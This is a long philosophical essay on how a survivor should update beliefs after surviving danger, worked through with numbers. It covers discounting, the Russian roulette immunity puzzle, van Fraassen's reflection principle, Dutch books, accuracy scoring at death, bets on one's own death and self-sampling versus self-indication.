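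In Fedus and colleagues' example, a stranger offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now. But if the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth $1.1 million divided by 1.2, or about $917,000, which is less than $1 million now. But if the offer is still good on day 365, it has a 99.7% chance of lasting one more day, so the extra $100,000 is worth the wait.

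Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, show that Sozou's result predicts that people will keep to their plans, though it is often used to explain why they abandon them. Someone who learns from survival becomes more patient as the planned date approaches. By day 365 she should have lowered her expected hazard from 20% a day to about 0.3%, so she still prefers to wait for day 366, as she planned. But people become less patient, as when they put money aside for Christmas in January and spend it in the summer. Death is also too rare to account for most impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, note that mortality alone predicts discount rates between ten and a hundred times smaller than the observed ones. Sozou's mathematics therefore correctly describes how a survivor should learn, but it explains only part of how people discount.

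### When survival teaches nothing

In all these examples the agent learns from survival because it started out unsure of the hazard. If Anna were certain that her set had a 1 in 10 chance of failing on each dive, a hundred safe dives would leave her just as certain of it, and she would conclude only that she had been lucky.

The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, illustrates this with a dinner party at which every guest has to fire a revolver at their own head. In one version, each revolver is either completely empty or completely full, so a guest who survives the first shot knows that their revolver is empty. In the other, every revolver has cartridges in half its chambers, and a guest who survives one shot still has a one-half chance of surviving the next. If empty and full revolvers are equally common in the first version, the chance of surviving the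 first shot is one half in both, but a guest learns something about the revolver by surviving only in the first version. Dynomight adds that nothing changes if the guests fire into the ground and go home if the gun goes off.

Between complete certainty and wide uncertainty there are intermediate cases. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a more general prior, the gamma distribution, which has a second number, a, for how sure the agent is of its estimate. The expected hazard after surviving until t is then k/(1 + kt/a). When a is 1 this is the exponential case, and as a grows the agent approaches certainty. Here is what it gives for a hazard that starts at 1% a year:

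| Certainty (a) | Standard deviation at the start | Expected hazard after 62 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.94% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| Complete | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Dynomight's main example is the yearly risk of nuclear war, using the 62 years since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. With Dynomight's broad prior, 62 years without nuclear war lower the estimated risk from 1% to 0.637% a year, while with a narrow prior they lower it only to 0.986%. People who disagree about whether those years are reassuring may be disagreeing about how much anyone knew about the risk in 1962.

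Mice may differ from each other in the same way. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of 26 mice exploring an arena with an unfamiliar object and no predators. Twelve "brave" mice soon approached the object confidently and later lost some interest in it, whereas nine "timid" ones stayed cautious throughout. In the model, each mouse starts with a belief about how likely an attack is and revises it after each safe visit to the object. The brave mice have flexible priors, and in the paper's example, the expected hazard is close to zero after ten visits. The timid mice have higher and more rigid priors, which ten safe visits barely change. They also keep their visits short, so they never find out whether a longer one would be safe. However, the model can't fully separate a rigid prior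 from a strong dislike of risk, so the timid mice may have learned that the object was fairly safe and stayed cautious anyway.

### The player who keeps winning

So far a long run of survivals has led to sensible conclusions. *Learning Russian Roulette*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which it seems to lead to an absurd one. A player has a six-chambered revolver with one bullet in it. She has spun the cylinder, pointed the gun at her head and pulled the trigger many times, and has always survived. She has also watched many other people play, and about one in six of them died each round. The post compares two hypotheses:

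- **A:** everyone, including her, has a 1 in 6 chance of dying in each round.
- **B:** everyone else has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, but she is certain to survive.

Surviving a round has probability 5/6 under A and 1 under B, so each survival favours B by 6 to 5. That is weak evidence, but it accumulates. Suppose she starts with odds of a billion to one against B.

| Rounds survived | Odds for or against B | Chance of living that long under A |
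|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110,000 to 1 against | 1 in 9,100 |
| 100 | 12 to 1 against | 1 in 83 million |
| 114 | 1.06 to 1 in favour | 1 in 1.06 billion |
| 139 | 101 to 1 in favour | 1 in 101 billion |

After 114 rounds she should think it slightly more likely than not that she can't lose, and after 139 she should be 99% sure. The post's author finds this unacceptable, as most people probably would.

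The last column makes this less alarming. Survival is certain under B, so if she had a one in n chance of surviving under A, her survival favors B by n to one. To overcome odds of a billion to one against B, she has to survive something that only about one ordinary player in a billion would. So hardly any ordinary players ever come to believe they are immune.

One commenter on the post suggests taking the prior literally, as if immune people really existed. Suppose one immune person and a billion ordinary people set out to play 114 rounds. On average, about one ordinary person will survive along with the immune one, so each survivor has roughly an even chance of being immune, which matches the calculation. Now suppose a billion times as many people, in the same proportion, set out to play 228 rounds. The survivors will be a billion immune people and about one ordinary person who was lucky.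 It would be strange to tell these survivors that they are wrong to think themselves immune.

The author replies that the player may not believe any such people exist, and may give B a probability of one in a billion only because she can't rule it out. If nobody is immune, then every player who comes to believe in B is mistaken. But the same is true of any far-fetched hypothesis that someone doesn't rule out. If I think the odds against my being clairvoyant are a billion to one, and I then call thirty coin tosses correctly, I should think it slightly more likely than not that I am clairvoyant. If nobody is clairvoyant, I have made the same mistake as the player, even though the coin tosses put no one's life at risk.

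However, I will soon call a toss wrongly and find out that I'm not clairvoyant, whereas the player can never find out that she isn't immune. Ordinary players who live long enough all become convinced of B and stay convinced until a round kills them. Someone watching her could discover the mistake, but if he started with the same prior, he should have the same credence in B as she does after 114 rounds.

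So we can answer the objection that Bayesian updating is unreliable here by pointing to the small number of mistaken players. That number doesn't show that one in a billion was a reasonable prior for B, and nothing she could live to see would lower her probability for B. AIXI, an idealised learning agent, is in a similar position. According to a theorem in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it becomes ever more convinced that a risky environment is safe.

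### Why other people's deaths don't help

The player has seen a great many people die, which is evidence against many hypotheses, such as that the revolvers are all empty. But it can't help her choose between A and B, because under both of them other people die one time in six. Each death she watches has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million deaths wouldn't favor one over the other.

Other people's deaths are evidence about her own risk only if she assumes that she is like them. Suppose she has watched 1,000 rounds, in which 167 people died and 833 survived, and has survived 114 rounds herself. If she assumes that everyone has the same unknown chance of survival, with a uniform prior, she can pool all 1,114 rounds. Laplace's rule then gives her a 948/1,116 chance of surviving the next round, or about 85%, slightly more than 5/6. If she assumes that her own chance has nothing to do with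 theirs, she can count only her own rounds, which give 115/116, or about 99%. The post's author points out that watching more people can't tell her which assumption is right, since she would always be inferring her own survival from something else.

In practice she would have better explanations than B to consider first. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her revolver is broken, she should think it more likely than not after 38 rounds, long before B becomes credible. But she can test this explanation safely by firing into the air. Several commenters suggest others, such as that she is hallucinating or has a habit of spinning the cylinder to a safe position. The author replies that every ordinary hypothesis has a second version that adds "but I will survive". The second version predicts everything she can observe at least as well as the first, and it becomes more probable relative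 to the first whenever she survives a round that might have killed her.

### Three proposed repairs

One response is to stop treating survival as evidence. The odds against B would then stay at a billion to one however long she played, but she would also be unable to learn from surviving that her revolver was empty. Suppose that 500 players have empty revolvers and 500 have revolvers with one bullet. After ten rounds, all of the first group and about 81 of the second are alive. A survivor who refuses to update will still think there is a 50% chance that her revolver is empty, although 86% of the survivors have empty ones. She could update on survival only when comparing ordinary hypotheses, but that amounts to deciding in advance not to believe B.

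She could do that openly by giving B a prior of zero. Then neither survival nor any other evidence would raise it, even if she really were immune and somebody showed her why. She also cannot exclude every hypothesis on which she is an exception, because some people are exceptions. Someone who nurses patients through one epidemic after another without falling ill may well be immune to the disease, and her continued health is good evidence that she is.

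A very small prior is easier to defend than zero, but it only postpones the problem. Each time she makes the prior ten times smaller, she needs between 12 and 13 more rounds to overcome it. Surviving 1,011 rounds would overcome even a prior of 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>. An ordinary player's chance of surviving that many rounds is also about 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>, so the smaller prior makes the mistake rarer but not impossible.

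The third proposal is to appeal to physics. Nothing we know about how revolvers work allows for a person they can't kill. The author objects that physics is only another way of learning from other cases, and that B could be the hypothesis that physics holds except when it would kill her. This objection is correct but incomplete, because physics also gives her more to check than whether she is alive.

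B doesn't specify *how* she survives. If the bullet fails to fire whenever it is under the hammer, she should find it there about one time in six when she opens the revolver after each round. Surviving and finding it somewhere else has a probability of 5/6 on this version of B, the same as under A, so a long run of such rounds favours neither. If instead the cylinder always stops in a safe position, she can test this by spinning it without firing and seeing where it stops. To avoid being ruled out by any of these checks, B has to be narrowed to something like "the cylinder always stops in a safe position, but only when I am about to shoot myself". Her survivals still favour that version by 6 to 5 a round. But it is so contrived that she should give it a much smaller prior than the vague claim that she is special, and she should expect to die long before her survivals could outweigh that prior.

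### Learning from outcomes that do no harm

Looking inside the revolver helps because it divides survival into different outcomes. Comparing two games shows how much this matters. In both, the player is out once a live round goes off, and the probabilities are the same whether the round kills her or only breaks a vase.

In the first game the revolver holds between one and five bullets, and she begins by thinking all five numbers equally likely, so she expects three. Each round she spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. After five clicks she should expect about 1.4 bullets, and should be 71% sure that there is only one. The clicks are evidence even though anyone still playing after five rounds must have heard five of them, because whether she is still playing depends on how many bullets there are. Sober missed this point in the firing squad case. Still, someone who objects that she has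 learned nothing is partly right, since she could have worked out all these figures before the first round, and as long as she is in the game she can only become more confident that there is one bullet.

In the second game, three of the revolver's six chambers always hold cartridges. Before each round, someone replaces the cartridges with new ones from a large supply, in which an unknown fraction b are blanks. She starts with a uniform prior over b. She survives a round if she hears either a click from an empty chamber or a harmless bang from a blank. A click has probability 1/2 whatever b is, so it is no evidence about the cartridges. A blank has probability b/2, so each one she hears is evidence that blanks are common. After L blanks, she should expect a fraction (L + 1)/(L + 2) of the cartridges to be blanks, which is Laplace's formula applied only to the rounds in which a cartridge was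 under the hammer.

Suppose three people have each survived ten rounds. The first heard five blanks and should expect b to be about 0.86. The second is deaf and knows only that she survived, so she should expect b to be about 0.83. The third heard ten clicks and no blanks, so she knows the chamber was empty every time. She has learned nothing about the cartridges and should still expect b to be 0.5, as she did at the start.

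The third player should estimate b at 0.5. If she takes her survival as given, she should start from the deaf player's estimate of 0.83, then lower it to 0.5 because she has heard no blanks. A survivor of ten rounds would probably have heard some if blanks were common. If she instead started from her original uniform prior, she would get only about 0.12 and wrongly conclude that she had evidence of danger. That prior described the cartridges before she had survived any rounds, so she can't combine it with reasoning that takes her survival as given.

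Harmless outcomes can also leave a survivor less confident than she was at the start. Suppose that the valve on a breathing set sometimes sticks for a moment and then frees itself, and that this happens more often with Anna's faulty sets than with her sound ones:

| | Smooth dive | Valve sticks | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound set | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faulty set | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The chances of dying and Anna's prior of 0.5 are the same as before. If the dive goes smoothly, her credence that the set is sound should rise to 0.81. If the valve sticks and she survives, it should fall to 0.2. So before the dive she can no longer predict what her credence will be if she survives, but she can still work out the average. About 81% of survivors have a smooth dive and 19% have a valve that sticks, so the average credence among survivors is 0.69, the same as when she could learn only that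 she had survived.

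## Can beliefs about one's own death satisfy the usual tests of coherence?

Before her first dive, Anna had a credence of 0.5 that her breathing set was sound. If she survived, her credence afterwards could only be 0.69. This predictable change looks suspicious. Philosophers have several tests of whether a person's credences are coherent over time, but most assume that the person will survive to hold beliefs and collect winnings from bets.

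A more extreme example makes the tests easier to apply. Anna has to switch on a device whose maker tossed a fair coin to decide how to build it. If the coin landed heads, the device is safe. If it landed tails, the device is dangerous and leaves her only a 10% chance of survival. Her credences beforehand are these:

| | Lives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe device | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dangerous device | 0.05 | 0.45 |

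Her credence that the device is dangerous is 1/2. If she survives, it should fall to 0.05 divided by 0.55, which is 1/11. If she dies, the device was certainly dangerous, but she won't be alive to believe it.

### Agreeing with one's future self

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, under which a person's present credence should equal the expected value of their future credence. If I think that tomorrow morning I am equally likely to be 70% or 90% confident of rain, I should be 80% confident of it now.

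Anna has a 55% chance of holding a credence of 1/11 tomorrow and a 45% chance of holding none. Multiplying 0.55 by 1/11 gives 0.05, which is far below her present 0.5. The average comes out right only if we include the outcome in which she dies, and enter a credence of 1 for it:

0.55 × 1/11 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

Anna will never hold that credence of 1, but Ben will if he is watching and she dies. So her credence today equals the credence she expects *Ben* to have tomorrow. Her credence is also right for today, since she knows that the coin was fair and has learned nothing else. To lower it to 1/11 now, she would have to assume that she will survive.

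*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) sets out several forms of the principle, and Anna doesn't fail all of them. The most general form requires my present credence to lie within the range of credences I may come to hold. Anna fails this, because the only credence she may come to hold is 1/11. We have just tried the averaging form, but van Fraassen derives it only for someone who is sure she will have a precise credence at the later time, and Anna isn't sure of that. The conditional form requires my credence in A, given that my later credence in A will be x, to be x. Anna satisfies this, because she will hold a credence of 1/11 only if she lives, and her present credence that the device is dangerous, given that she lives, is already 1/11.

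This makes the case seem much less paradoxical. Anna doesn't know that she will hold this belief tomorrow, only that she will hold it if she has any opinion then. If she did know that she would reasonably hold it tomorrow, it would be odd to refuse to hold it today. If a reliable oracle told her that she was going to survive, she should change her credence to 1/11 immediately.

Van Fraassen argues that if I am certain that I will be dead at some later time, the principle doesn't apply to that time, so I can't violate it. In a note, he adds that people usually can't rule out the death of their own mind, and that he would not count what happens then as an opinion of his. Excluding death in this way protects the conditional form, but it makes Anna violate the range form, because her 1/2 falls outside the range precisely when we leave out the outcome in which she dies.

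His own defence of the range form shows why it fails here. A weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m., although by his own procedures any data that arrive overnight will bring the figure below 20% by 8 a.m. Over many such days, the evening and morning forecasts can't both match how often it rains, so his procedures must be faulty. But this argument depends on both forecasts covering the same days. A coastal radio station might be hit by a storm on half of all nights, with each storm having a nine in ten chance of destroying the transmitter. Each evening the station gives a 50% chance of a storm. Each morning the announcer, knowing only that the transmitter still works, gives a 1 in 11 chance that a storm struck. In 200 nights there will be about 100 storms and 110 morning broadcasts, about 10 of which follow a storm. Both forecasts are accurate, although the morning figure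 is always lower, because the morning forecasts cover only the nights the transmitter survived.

### Restricted versions of the principle

*Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that the reflection principle does not hold in general. Most of the well-known counterexamples involve someone whose future judgement is poor. In one of David Christensen's, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it shouldn't become 99% confident now. Richard Jeffrey therefore restricted the principle to changes of mind that the person considers reasonable. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives a more exact condition, which is that people must obey the principle only if they are certain that they will conditionalize and that what they conditionalize on will be true.

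Neither restriction excuses Anna from the range form, because if she survives, she will conditionalize correctly on something true. Her case instead violates one of Briggs's background assumptions, that the things a person might learn exclude each other and together cover every case. "I lived" and "I died" cover every case, but Anna can learn only the first. Van Fraassen's proof that anyone who conditionalizes will satisfy the range form relies on the same assumption.

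Briggs also offers a formula for people who expect to reason badly. They should take their future credence and subtract the amount by which they expect it to exceed what their evidence will then support. For someone about to take LSQ who expects no real evidence that she can fly, the correction cancels the drug's effect and leaves her present credence unchanged. For Anna the correction is zero, because 1/11 is exactly what her evidence will support if she lives. Her credences of 1/2 and 1/11 are both correct, and they differ because the second takes her survival as given.

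A mortal agent should therefore satisfy a conditional version of the principle. Her credence given that she survives should equal the average of the credences she might then have. Her unconditional credence should equal the average of the credences that a bystander might later have, if the bystander starts with the same information and will learn the result whether or not she survives.

### Bets before and after

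Van Fraassen first defended the principle with an argument about betting. In the 1995 paper he still uses that argument as an illustration, but he no longer wants to rely on it. A boy called Pierino values one block at three marbles today, but knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He will swap three marbles for a block now and give nine blocks to get the marbles back next year, which leaves him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Philosophers call an arrangement like this, with bets or trades made at different times, a diachronic Dutch book.

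The same trick doesn't work against Anna. Today she would pay $220 for a ticket that pays $440 if the device is dangerous. Tomorrow, if she is alive, she would sell the ticket for $40. A bookmaker who arranges both trades makes $180 from her if she lives. But if she dies, he can't buy the ticket back, and he owes her estate $440 because the device was dangerous. Pust's bookmaker, by contrast, sells tickets against a customer's own existence and never has to pay that customer. Anna has a 55% chance of losing $180 and a 45% chance of gaining $220. Her expected loss and expected gain are both $99, so the trades are exactly fair. Briggs points out that the Dutch book for the reflection principle works only if the person's later credence will be well defined, and death violates that condition.

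Suppose Anna instead plans to keep her credence in danger at 1/2 if she survives, perhaps because she reasons as Sober once did about the prisoner. For $40, she sells the bookmaker a ticket today that pays $440 if the device is dangerous, and they agree to cancel the deal if she dies. She thinks the price is fair because her credence in danger given survival is 1/11. If she survives, she will think the ticket is worth $220 and buy it back at that price. She will then have lost $180, or 9/22 of the stake, whether or not the device is dangerous.

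If Anna dies, however, the bookmaker cancels the first deal and can't make the second, so she loses nothing, and the trades don't yet amount to a Dutch book. The standard construction, which Briggs sets out, solves this by adding a side bet on whether the evidence will arrive. Here the side bet is on Anna's survival. The bookmaker pays her $81 if she lives, and she pays him $99 if she dies. She puts the odds of her survival at 55 to 45, so she thinks this bet is fair too.

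| | Anna lives | Anna dies |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket and buying it back | −$180 | $0 |
| Side bet on her survival | +$81 | −$99 |
| Total | −$99 | −$99 |

So she loses $99 either way. If Anna dies, only the bookmaker needs to find out, and he can then send the bill to her estate.

Whether Anna faces a sure loss depends on whether she cares about money her estate loses. If she cares about her heirs as much as about herself, the loss in the right-hand column matters to her as much as the one in the left. If a dollar she leaves behind is worth only half as much to her as a dollar she lives to spend, the bookmaker can ask for $198 on her death instead of $99, and she will still think the side bet fair. As long as she places some value on money after her death and her estate can pay, he can find a large enough sum. If she places no value on it, no bet can make her worse off if she dies,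 so a sure loss is impossible.

That is a poor defence of her plan, because even without the side bet, the two trades can never gain her anything, and she thinks there is a 55% chance that they will cost her $180. Her average loss is $99 with or without the side bet, which only moves some of the loss from one outcome to the other. Anyone who insists that irrationality requires a loss in every outcome can't call Anna irrational if she doesn't care about her estate. It seems more reasonable to say that a plan is already defective if it can lose money, can't gain any, and has an alternative that avoids the loss. Here the alternative is to conditionalize.

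*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes how the reflection principle has damaged confidence in Dutch book arguments about beliefs over time. Van Fraassen showed that people who violate the principle are open to a Dutch book, just as people who refuse to conditionalize are. Some philosophers found the principle so implausible that they concluded all such arguments must be faulty. Christensen, for instance, compares one person's beliefs at different times to the beliefs of two people, which nobody expects to agree. Briggs replies that people couldn't plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves were as unconnected as two strangers. On Briggs's view, the Dutch book for conditionalization reveals real incoherence, while the one for the reflection principle reveals only self-doubt, a person's suspicion that her own beliefs are or will be defective.

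Anna's case separates the two arguments without appealing to self-doubt. When she plans to conditionalize, she has no doubts about her future judgement and the bookmaker can't exploit her, but he can if she plans to keep 1/2. Christensen's comparison doesn't help her defend the plan to keep 1/2, because the conflict exists before she touches the device. She already thinks that the chance of danger, given that she lives, is 1/11, yet she intends to bet as if it were 1/2.

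### How to score a missing credence

Some philosophers prefer to set money aside and ask which credences are likely to be closest to the truth. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only rule for changing one's credences that maximises expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good it is to have particular credences in a particular state of the world. One common measure penalises a credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false.

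Let x be the credence in danger that Anna plans to hold if she survives. There is a 50% chance that she will live and the device will be safe, which brings a penalty of x², and a 5% chance that she will live although the device is dangerous, which brings a penalty of (1 − x)². So the part of her expected penalty that comes from the outcomes in which she lives is

0.50 × x² + 0.05 × (1 − x)².

If she keeps x at 1/2, this is about 0.138. If she conditionalizes, so that x is 1/11, it is about 0.045, which is the minimum.

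We still need a score for the 45% of cases in which she has no credence. Any fixed number will do, because it adds the same amount to her expected penalty whatever x is and so can't change which x is best. But we mustn't score her after her death as if she held the credence she had planned to hold if she survived. Her expected penalty would then be 0.5 × x² + 0.5 × (1 − x)², which is smallest when x is 1/2, so her best plan would be to learn nothing from surviving.

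The second formula applies to a different question. If Anna writes one number in a notebook that someone will read whether she lives or dies, she should write 1/2. If the notebook will be burned unless she lives to read it, she should write 1/11. A credence she holds only if she survives is like the second number.

Pruss (2026), in *Epistemic utilities and death*, proves that a lifetime score, which adds up the scores of a person's credences at every moment of her life, remains proper even if the time of her death is random. A scoring rule is proper if nobody who uses it ever expects to do better with credences other than her own. Pruss had conjectured that random death might make the lifetime score improper. His rule gives a future moment a score of 0 if the person is dead by then. If she is alive, it gives her the ordinary score for the credences she gets by conditionalizing on being alive.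 Given that she survives, those credences have at least as high an expected score as any others. Multiplying the expected scores by her chance of surviving doesn't change which is larger, and the outcomes in which she dies add 0 to each.

Under Pruss's rule, the score for tomorrow depends only on what Anna believes *given* that she lives. Two people who agree about everything on that condition will get the same score for tomorrow in every outcome, even if one thought she had a 45% chance of dying and the other a 99% chance. To use accuracy to work out how confident Anna should be that she will die, we have to score the credence she holds today, while she is certainly alive. That score counts in every outcome, including those in which she dies a moment later. Today's score therefore favours a credence of 1/2 in danger, while tomorrow's favours 1/11. These don't conflict, because 1/11 is the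 credence in danger given that she lives.

The choice of 0 is harmless only because Anna's opinions don't affect whether she lives. If we used the same scores to decide whether she should switch on the device, the choice would matter a great deal. On a scale of penalties, 0 is a perfect score, so a dead person would do as well as someone who is certain of every truth and makes no mistakes. On a scale where knowledge earns points, a dead person would miss out on them. People who model an artificial agent's death as a state with zero reward face a similar problem.

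Another accuracy argument needs no score for the dead. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends a proposal its author first made with Hannes Leitgeb. On this proposal, the agent chooses her new credences after the evidence arrives, counting only the outcomes it leaves open. Once Anna has survived, she can ignore the 0.45 and weigh the remaining outcomes by her old credences in them, 0.50 and 0.05. She then minimises the same sum as before and again gets 1/11. This works well for a survivor, but it can't help someone choosing a plan beforehand.

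Pruss notes that his own argument requires that living people can always tell they are alive. Someone asleep is alive but can't tell, so the important boundary is between having and not having credences, regardless of exactly where death begins. Suppose the device puts everyone who survives it to sleep for a day. At noon the next day, Anna will have no credence that she can revise, whether she is dead or asleep, so both cases should get the fixed score.

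### What a bet on one's own death reveals

So far we have assumed that the bookmaker knows what Anna believes. If he had to work out her beliefs from her bets, those about her own death would be among the hardest to infer. Someone who buys a lot of life insurance may expect to die soon, or may just want to provide for her children. The insurance pays out only after her death, so how much she will pay for it depends both on how likely she thinks her death is and on how much she cares about the money.

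Let p be her credence that she will die, and v the value to her of a dollar left behind, compared with a dollar she lives to spend. She is thinking of buying a ticket that pays $1 on her death, at a price of q. If she lives, she loses q. If she dies, her estate gains 1 − q, which she values at v times as much. The price is fair to her when

(1 − p) × q = p × v × (1 − q).

Before she switches on the device, p is 0.45. These are the prices she would think fair for two tickets that each pay $100:

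| Value to her of a dollar after her death | Ticket on her own death | Ticket on the device being dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $62 | $66 |
| $1.00 | $45 | $50 |
| $0.50 | $29 | $35 |
| $0.10 | $8 | $16 |
| Nothing | $0 | $9 |

Anna's credences are the same in every row, but in the last row, where she doesn't care about her estate, she bets as though she were certain to live. She already prices the other ticket at 1/11 of what it pays, the same price she will give it if she survives. Her bets therefore match what the reflection principle seemed to require, although her credences rightly do not.

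Nor can the bookmaker infer her credence from the price she pays. A price of $29 for the ticket on her death is consistent with a credence of 0.45 if she values posthumous money at half its face value, 0.29 if she values it in full, or 0.8 if she values it at about a tenth.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of money depends on which state of the world occurs. A famous example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage had shown how to derive a person's credences from their preferences among bets, if those preferences meet certain conditions. In the example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone offers him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances.

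*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works out what probabilities Savage's method would infer from Mr. Smith's bets, depending on how his wife's death would affect him. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he won't bet any money on it, and the method gives her death a probability of zero. If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, the method gives her a 2 in 3 chance of survival. In both cases his preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, so an observer couldn't tell from his bets that the inferred probability is wrong.

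Sometimes an observer can tell from a person's bets that they are a poor measure of his credences. Suppose that Mr. Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that each extra dollar would matter less to him than the one before. Baccelli models this by giving a sum of money a value equal to its square root if she dies, and equal to the sum itself if she lives. Mr. Smith can bet on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 1/2, or on an event with a probability of 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he prefers to bet on the other event, because a tenth of 100 is 10 and half of the square root of 100 is only 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death, because a tenth of 9 is 0.9 and half of the square root of 9 is 1.5. Judging by his bets, an observer would have to conclude that he thinks her death less likely than the other event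 when the prize is large and more likely when it is small. But Mr. Smith isn't being inconsistent, because his credences are the same throughout.

Anna is in a worse position than Mr. Smith, since he will at least be alive to receive his winnings. She may also be able to influence the result of a bet on her own death, a problem economists call moral hazard. Her bets would then partly reflect what she intends to do, not only what she expects to happen.

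Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we could ask Anna how she would divide $100 between an account she can use if she lives and a legacy her heirs get if she dies, supposing she had exactly a 50% chance of dying. Her answers to questions like this would show how much she values money after her death, and we could then use her real bets to find her real credence. But the situations are imaginary, so she has nothing at stake in her answers. Betting was attractive because it seemed to reveal what people believe without relying on what they tell us. For beliefs about their own death, we have to rely on what they tell us at some point, and we could also simply ask Anna how likely she thinks she is to die.

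## What do self-sampling and self-indication tell a survivor?

So far we have considered one person facing one danger, but many dangers threaten a lot of people at once. Suppose a survivor knows that either everyone who faced a danger lived or nearly everyone died. What she should conclude may depend on how many people faced it, and on some views it also depends on people who were never in danger or who haven't been born yet. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are the best-known rules for taking these numbers into account.

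### The two formulas

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. That class might be all humans, all intelligent beings or some narrower group, and SSA doesn't specify which. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers it implies are in your situation.

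Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, turns both rules into formulas. Let |C| be the number of observers in your reference class if hypothesis H is true, and let |D| be the number of them who have the same evidence as you. Then

SSA: P(H | your evidence) ∝ P(H) × |D| / |C|

SIA: P(H | your evidence) ∝ P(H) × |D|

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each hypothesis and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

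|C| is missing from the second formula because it cancels. Neal treats SIA as an adjustment that comes before SSA. Your existence counts as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so you first multiply each prior by |C|, and SSA then divides by |C| again. The choice of reference class therefore makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. Neal calls this combination SSA+SIA, but many people simply call it SIA.

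### When there is only one of you

With one agent and no duplicates, both rules reduce to ordinary conditionalization. Suppose Anna is the only person who ever lives. After she surfaces, |D| is 1 in the two possibilities from her original table where she lives and 0 in the two where she dies. SIA therefore leaves 0.45 for a sound set and 0.20 for a faulty one, so her credence that the set is sound is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69, as before. SSA also divides by |C|, but |C| is 1 in every case because Anna existed whether or not she survived, so SSA gives 0.69 too.

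Other people don't change this if all four possibilities contain the same number of them, because |C| then cancels again. Bostrom notes in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* that the reference class is sometimes irrelevant when the hypotheses agree about the number of observers, but becomes crucial when they disagree.

We can reach the same result without either rule. Suppose two roads lead through a wood. There is a 50% chance that somebody has tampered with one of them, and the left and right roads are equally likely to be the one. Anna takes the left road and comes out safely. Her credence that somebody tampered with the right road should rise from 1/4 to 1/3. Nobody would dispute this if the tampering were a fallen tree or a coat of paint, but if it were a bomb, someone might object that Anna could never have found out that she had chosen the wrong road.

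But suppose the bomb has a fuse that hisses for a minute before the explosion. During that minute Anna is alive whichever road has the bomb, so when she hears no hissing she should raise her credence to 1/3 in the ordinary way. When the minute is over she has no reason to change it back. If an instant explosion would make a difference, her credence about the right-hand road has to depend on the length of the fuse, and perhaps on whether her brain would have had time to notice the blast.

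### Ten agents and a coin

Suppose that ten agents exist and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, all ten live. If it lands tails, the experimenter kills nine at random. You are one of the ten, you know all this, and you find yourself alive afterward. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

| Rule and reference class | If heads | If tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
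| SIA | 10 in your situation | 1 in your situation | 10/11 |
| SSA, everyone who ever lived | 10 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 | 10/11 |
| SSA, observer-moments | 10 out of 20 | 1 out of 11 | 11/13 |
| SSA, only those now alive | 10 out of 10 | 1 out of 1 | 1/2 |

Conditionalizing on your survival also gives 10/11. Before the toss, your chance of surviving was 1 on heads and 1/10 on tails, so your survival favours heads by ten to one.

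The third row uses observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. Bostrom introduces them in *Observation Selection Theory* because people can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are. Suppose each agent has one moment before the toss and each survivor has one after it. If the coin landed heads, 10 of the 20 moments come after the toss, and if it landed tails, one of the 11 does. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/11 gives a survivor odds of 11 to 2 on heads.

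The answer of 1/2 in the last row rests on the same reasoning as Sober's early view of the firing squad. If the reference class contains only people who are alive now, everyone in it is certain to have survived, so survival can't favour either result.

We can see what is wrong with this by changing the case so that nobody dies. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, the experimenter gives nine of the agents blue coats instead of killing them, and that everyone else gets a red coat. You see that your coat is red. That should surely make you favour heads by ten to one. But if your reference class contains only people who know they have red coats, everyone in it has a red coat however the coin landed, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

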